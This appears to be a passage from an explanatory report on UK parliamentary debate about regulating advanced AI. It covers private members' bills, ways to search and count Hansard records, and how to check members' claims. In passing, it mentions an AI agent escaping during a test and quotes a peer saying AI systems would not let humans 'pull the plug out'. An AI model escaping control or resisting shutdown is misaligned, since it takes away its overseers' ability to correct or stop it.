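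Davies and Lake both called this the first debate on regulating advanced AI in the Commons chamber. The claim holds only if "advanced" is read narrowly, because MPs had held a general debate on artificial intelligence there on 29 June 2023, three months after the government published a white paper on how to regulate it. They also argued about binding rules for the most powerful models that November, when Michelle Donelan reported on the Bletchley summit, although that was a ministerial statement followed by questions. Lake's debate may well have been the first in the chamber devoted entirely to regulating advanced AI, but MPs had already discussed the question there, and the Lords had debated it in July 2023.

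A second press report gives the wrong date. In *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*, Mansfield (2026) wrote on the afternoon of 26 October that the debate would take place "this evening". UK Parliament's *Order Paper for 26 October 2026* (2026), the Commons agenda for that day, lists no debate on AI in either the chamber or Westminster Hall. The main business was a bill on unsafe cladding, and the short debate at the end of the day was about children in care.

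The October debate almost certainly did not take place. Lake called the November debate the first ever, which he would hardly have done if he had led one on the same subject three weeks earlier. An agenda does not prove that a debate took place, because the House sometimes changes its business at short notice.

### Lord Holmes's bill

Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, has made the most sustained attempt to write general rules on AI into law. The main provision of his private member's bill, the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill, would create an AI Authority. The authority would check that existing regulators were taking account of AI, look for gaps between their responsibilities, and accredit independent auditors. It would have to follow principles close to those in the 2023 white paper.

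The bill would also require ministers to make regulations covering businesses:

- Any business that develops, deploys or uses AI would need a designated AI officer, responsible for its safe and unbiased use.
- Anyone training AI would have to give the authority a record of the third-party data and intellectual property they used, and confirm that they had consent.
- Companies selling products or services that involve AI would have to label them clearly and let customers give or refuse consent.

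These duties would apply much more widely than Labour's promised law on frontier developers. For example, a small firm using AI to sort job applications would need an AI officer. But the bill has no specific test that a frontier model must pass before release, and no power designed to stop a company from training one. It would do more to address biased hiring than loss of control.

The Lords passed the bill in May 2024 and sent it to the Commons, but it fell when Parliament dissolved that month for the general election. Holmes reintroduced it in March 2025, after the change of government, but the second version did not get as far as the first.

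Holmes raised the idea in the Lords again on 4 June 2026, this time through a Question for Short Debate. He asked for the government's view of the case for "a cross-sector AI regulation bill" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). This type of debate cannot advance a bill, and Holmes had only eight minutes to speak.

Lord Harper, a fellow Conservative, opposed a single AI regulator. He preferred to have existing regulators apply a set of principles and balance them against their duties to support growth and innovation (Parallel Parliament, 2026). That was the policy of the Conservative government he had served in.

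Holmes's bill would leave existing regulators in place, so he and Harper disagree mainly about whether regulators will coordinate without a body whose job is to make them. Harper's approach avoids the cost of a new authority and keeps decisions with people who know their own industries. But it may leave nobody responsible for a danger outside every regulator's remit, such as an AI agent escaping during a test.

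### The bill to ban superintelligence

Alex Sobel, the Labour MP for Leeds Central and Headingley, has a private member's bill that would prohibit the development of superintelligence, which does not yet exist. The campaign group ControlAI drafted the bill, called the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. Holmes, by contrast, wants to regulate AI that businesses already use.

This makes the definition crucial, because a ban that applied only once a system had exceeded human abilities would come too late to prevent the danger. An effective ban would have to identify warning signs during development, such as a model's ability to improve itself, and give somebody the power to halt the work. If it set the limit too low, it could also stop useful research. A British ban would need other countries to adopt something similar, for the same reason as the moratorium debated in January.

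In September 2026 more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Andy Burnham asking him to support the bill. BriefTea's *UK lawmakers urge Andy Burnham to ban superintelligent AI*, a short summary of a *Guardian* report, mentions expert warnings behind the call, including an Anthropic employee's estimate of a more than 10% chance that superintelligence could wipe out humanity. That figure is a personal judgement, since there is no established method for calculating it.

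*70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported on 15 September that the government had rejected the bill, saying it was not the right approach. BriefTea adds that the government was exploring future interventions. Rejecting this bill did not rule out other laws on frontier AI.

Seventy signatures are a lot for such a drastic proposal, but the two Houses together have well over a thousand members, and the letter does not show what the rest think.

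In September, Sobel's bill still lacked government support, which a private member's bill usually needs because ministers control most of the time in the Commons. Its main debate, the second reading, would take place in the chamber. If Lake was right that the chamber had never debated regulating advanced AI before 19 November, the bill had not reached its second reading by then.

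## How can the record be searched, counted and checked?

A reader who knows the speaker and date of a speech about AI can easily find it in Hansard. It is much harder to find every speech on AI safety, because members use different words for the same subject and often mention AI while talking about something else.

### Search tools

Readers can search the Hansard website for a word, an exact phrase or a member's name, or pick a date from a calendar. Each day's page offers a PDF of the whole day and shows which version of the text it holds. The Commons page for 4 February in Hansard (2026) holds the "corrected (daily) version", last updated on 9 June, four months after the sitting. Anyone quoting from the site should note when they copied the text.

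Search results depend heavily on the terms used. A search for "AI Safety Institute" will miss most references to that body since it changed its name. A search for "superintelligence" may miss members who are worried about it but talk about "advanced AI" or "loss of control".

For larger projects, Parliament provides a free public API (application programming interface), which lets a program request speeches directly. Each record contains the text, the date, the House and the speaker's title. It should also include an identification number for the speaker, but *Framing Migration* (Ghafouri, McNeil and colleagues, 2025) found that most records from before 2005 lack one. This hardly affects research on AI safety, since nearly all the relevant speeches date from 2023 or later. The API does not supply the speaker's party, so researchers have to get that from Parliament's separate data on members.

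The government has built its own search tool, Parlex, on the same data. The pilot includes about 400 civil servants, according to *Parlex*, an official description that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published in December 2025. Ministers' private offices use the tool to prepare briefings and get ready for debates. The public cannot use it because it accepts connections only from government networks.

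Parlex uses semantic search, which looks for similar meanings instead of matching words. A language model turns each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. Parlex does the same to the user's query and returns the passages whose numbers are closest. A civil servant searching for "loss of control" might find Lord Fairfax's remark that AI systems "would not allow us to pull the plug out", which a search for the exact phrase would miss.

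Parlex can also write summaries with citations. In December 2025 it used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and DSIT was still evaluating how well it worked. The department tells users never to treat a summary as a definitive source, and warns that Parlex may miss tone and wider political context. It holds Hansard only from 2020, which is early enough for the AI safety debate. It also holds written questions from 2014, which is an advantage because Hansard no longer prints the answers.

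### Counting mentions of AI

The best-known counts come from the AI Index, an annual report by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI). In 2021 it counted each remark in the UK Parliament that contained "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning". A remark counted once even if the speaker repeated the phrase, but a member who used it again later in the debate could add another. The count left out remarks that used only the abbreviations "AI" or "ML". For the US Congress, the index counted a whole event only once, so the British and American totals were not comparable.

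Counting only the phrases "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning" can miss an entire exchange about AI. In the Lords exchange of 3 February 2026, Baroness Berger asked when superintelligence would arrive and how it would affect the country. All 16 remarks in the text on Parallel Parliament (2026) contain "AI", but none contains either phrase, so the exchange scores zero. Lord Ranger's "artificial general intelligence" doesn't count because "general" separates the two words.

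| Rule | Score for the exchange of 3 February |
|---|---|
| Remarks containing "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning" (the 2021 rule) | 0 |
| Remarks containing "AI" | 16 |
| Remarks containing "superintelligence" or "superintelligent" | 5 |

Twelve days earlier, Lord Pitkeathley had asked the government about the risks and opportunities of "rapidly advancing artificial intelligence", according to Parallel Parliament (2026). The 2021 rule would count his question. The two peers raised similar subjects, and the scores differ only because they worded them differently.

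Counting "AI" as well would solve this problem, but it would also pick up passages with little about safety. Ranger spent much of his remark on 3 February asking how small AI companies could win government contracts, and Lord Leong's answer was about funding for those companies. In farming debates, "AI" can also stand for avian influenza.

The newest edition of the index with a UK figure is Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025). It gives the UK 710 mentions between 2016 and 2024, behind Spain with 1,200 and just ahead of Ireland with 659. Stanford HAI counted each legislative session that included the phrase "artificial intelligence" once, however many times members used it. "Session" probably means a sitting or a debate here, because the UK Parliament had far fewer than 710 sessions in the usual Westminster sense of roughly a year. A passing reference therefore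 counts as much as a three-hour debate.

Totals from different editions of the AI Index cannot be read as a series. HolonIQ's *Number of Mentions of AI in Legislative Proceedings by Country, 2016–22 (Sum)* (2023), a copy of an earlier AI Index chart, gives the UK 1,092 mentions, the most of any country. A later count was about a third lower, even though it covered two more years. The world total for 2023 also fell, from 2,175 in Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* to 1,557 in the 2025 edition, although the list of countries had changed too. The drop in the UK figure reflects only a change in method, but a reader comparing the two counts could mistake it for a loss of interest in AI in Parliament.

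Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) has no section on parliamentary mentions. It counts AI laws passed by G20 countries instead.

### What larger studies of speeches can and cannot measure

Researchers now use language models to sort speeches by meaning after a keyword search. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, used this method to study how politicians in 33 national parliaments talk about AI and work. They collected 1,514,950 speeches from January 2023 to April 2026. A broad set of keywords picked out 19,411 that might be about AI, and a language model kept the 5,317 that dealt with work. The researchers chose broad keywords because they could remove false matches later but could not recover missed speeches.

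They also checked the model against human judgement. Its decisions on whether a speech was relevant matched the lead coder's in 97.8% of 538 cases. On 190 speeches chosen to be difficult, its decisions matched a second coder's in 85.8%. These are good results, but they don't measure how many relevant speeches the keyword search missed.

Of the responses to AI's effects on work that speakers proposed, 55.2% involved promoting or investing in AI, 21.8% regulation or restriction, 20.6% training and 2.3% compensation for workers. Parties in government were more likely than opposition parties to describe AI as an opportunity. Labour fits this international pattern, since it demanded binding rules in opposition and became more cautious in office after the 2024 election. Chueri and Törnberg do not claim, however, that entering government causes such a change.

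Their design would need changes to work well for AI safety in Britain, because it used only debates in the main chamber of each lower house, which for the UK means the Commons. A safety study built the same way would leave out Lord Ravensdale's debate in 2023, all the Lords exchanges of early 2026, and probably the Westminster Hall debate of December 2025. It would miss most of the long speeches on superintelligence, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that Parliament had barely discussed the subject.

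Counting calls for regulation would not solve this, because in the same study the largest group of speeches calling for regulation or restriction, at 36.1%, was about copyright and protecting the creative industries and media. A researcher interested in safety has to record which danger each speaker wants to regulate.

Ghafouri and colleagues used the Hansard API to study migration debates in both Houses. They searched debates from 1800 to July 2025 for words such as "refugee", "asylum" and "immigration", and collected 118,603 UK statements. A language model then discarded 14.7% of them, roughly 17,400, because they were not about migration to the UK. Some were about Palestinians moving to Egypt and Jordan. The share discarded for the US Congress was 3.4%.

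A study of AI safety would probably have to discard a much larger share, because most of what members say about AI in hospitals, schools, farming and economic growth has nothing to do with losing control of it. Only about 27% of the speeches found by Chueri and Törnberg's keywords were about work. Any count of AI safety speeches that relies on keywords alone is likely to be far too high, too low, or too high in some places and too low in others.

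The migration study also had to deal with speakers who seemed to take both sides. The model first labelled each statement as supportive of migrants, opposed, mixed or neither. Ghafouri and colleagues then made it choose a final label for the mixed ones, without allowing "mixed" as an answer, and most of them became opposed. They calculated the net tone of a group of statements as:

net tone = (supportive statements − opposed statements) ÷ all statements

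If 40 of 100 statements are supportive, 25 opposed and 35 neither, the net tone is +0.15. Researchers using this measure found that Labour was consistently more supportive than the Conservatives, and that the overall tone was most negative in 2025.

A similar score for AI regulation would be easy to calculate but hard to interpret. A model that had to choose between "for" and "against" could give either label to Leong's promise to "legislate where necessary". Either label would hide his refusal to commit himself, the most useful part of his answer.

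### Checking what members say

Hansard is very good evidence that a member made a claim, but poor evidence that the claim is true. For example, according to Parallel Parliament, Lord Fairfax told peers on 8 January 2026 that the chief executive of Anthropic "has assessed the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%". He did not say where the figure came from.

Fairfax's figure appears to come from an interview that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the podcaster Logan Bartlett in October 2023. Amodei put at 10% to 25% the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation. He included misuse of AI by people or countries, and conflict between countries, as well as failures of the AI itself. Fairfax had the numbers right but made the outcome more specific and more extreme, since a catastrophe for civilisation need not destroy humanity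 or be caused by AI acting on its own.

Fairfax also shortened a quotation. His formal question, printed above the speech, quotes the head of MI5 on "potential future risks" from autonomous AI. In the speech he began the quotation at "risks", which makes the danger sound more immediate. Readers can check this without an outside source because both versions are on the same page.

Ranger's claim on 3 February is harder to check. He said that "most experts predict" artificial general intelligence between 2040 and 2045, "if at all", but named neither the experts nor a survey. He also equated it with the singularity, which usually means runaway technological change. The closest well-known evidence is a survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues in late 2023. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. That date is near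 Ranger's range, but it does not show that most of the researchers expected this between 2040 and 2045, and the survey was more than two years old when he spoke.

Leong had mentioned 2030 a few minutes earlier. The two statements don't strictly contradict, since he spoke of "some" experts and Ranger of "most". But a campaigner and a sceptic could each quote the statement that suited them, with an accurate Hansard reference to the same exchange.

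Other claims from that day are easier to check because the speaker named a source. Lord Tarassenko cited the second *International AI Safety Report*, published the same day, when he said that AI was improving faster than expected. Viscount Colville said that the California AI Transparency Act requires developers to publish assessments of catastrophic risks, but he seems to have named the wrong law. Stanford HAI describes that Act as covering detection tools and labels for AI-generated content, and separately lists SB 53, the Californian law on safety disclosures. Leong told Colville he was right to raise the issue and did not correct him.

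Briefings from the parliamentary libraries are a good place to start checking the record. The House of Lords Library published a footnoted briefing before Fairfax's debate, so readers can trace the briefing's claims to their sources.

Researchers should also compare copies. In one of Leong's answers on 3 February, Parallel Parliament has "principal SPACE framework" where Westminster Brief has "principals-based approach". He almost certainly said "principles-based", the government's usual description of its policy. Westminster Brief also leaves out the speakers' names and prints his last answer twice, so a program counting remarks in that copy would count it twice. Its AI-generated subject tags come with a warning to verify them before use.

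### Who speaks, and who helps them

The members who speak about AI safety are not a random sample of Parliament. Backbenchers choose which debates to attend, and those who think superintelligence is an urgent danger have more reason to turn up than those who have never thought about it.

Campaigners also help some speakers. Fairfax thanked ControlAI for its support "in preparing this speech". Three weeks later, Lord Hunt opened the debate on a moratorium by thanking the group for "the support it is giving me", according to Parallel Parliament (2026). Iqbal Mohamed had thanked PauseAI in December.

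Shared briefings arguably distort the record. One well-organised group supported the peers who opened both January debates on superintelligence, and it also drafted Alex Sobel's bill. If several members use the same briefing, their speeches may repeat the same quotations and statistics, including any mistakes. A researcher who counts these speeches as independent opinions will overestimate how many people reached the same conclusion on their own.

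However, members have always taken advice from outside groups, and when they acknowledge it, readers can check its influence. Readers who know that ControlAI helped Fairfax can compare his speech with the group's published material. Help with a speech also doesn't mean that the group supplied the opinion. Fairfax said that he had first spoken about the subject in his twenties, after reading a book on AI, and had raised it again two years before this debate.

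The acknowledgements are useful but patchy. Fairfax described ControlAI as "a company working in this area", which could lead a reader to think it develops AI. Berger did not mention the group in either of her remarks on 3 February. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that by July she was leading ControlAI's campaign for the government to recognise superintelligence as such a threat. That does not show that she had the group's help in February, but nobody could find the connection from the exchange itself.

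Business interests are an outside influence too, alongside campaigners. On 3 February Lord Clement-Jones declared that he was a consultant on AI regulation for the law firm DLA Piper. Ranger, who praised the government's "proportionate approach" to regulation, declared that he had co-founded an alliance of more than 200 small AI businesses. A researcher who discounts speeches by members who had help from ControlAI should also discount speeches by members with business interests.

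Support for campaigns outside the debates is another measure of opinion. According to Ahmed, more than 125 lawmakers backed the July campaign, far more than spoke in any of the Lords debates on superintelligence. Backing a campaign takes less effort than preparing a speech, so the number is a poor measure of how strongly they feel. But it suggests that some members who do not speak are worried too.
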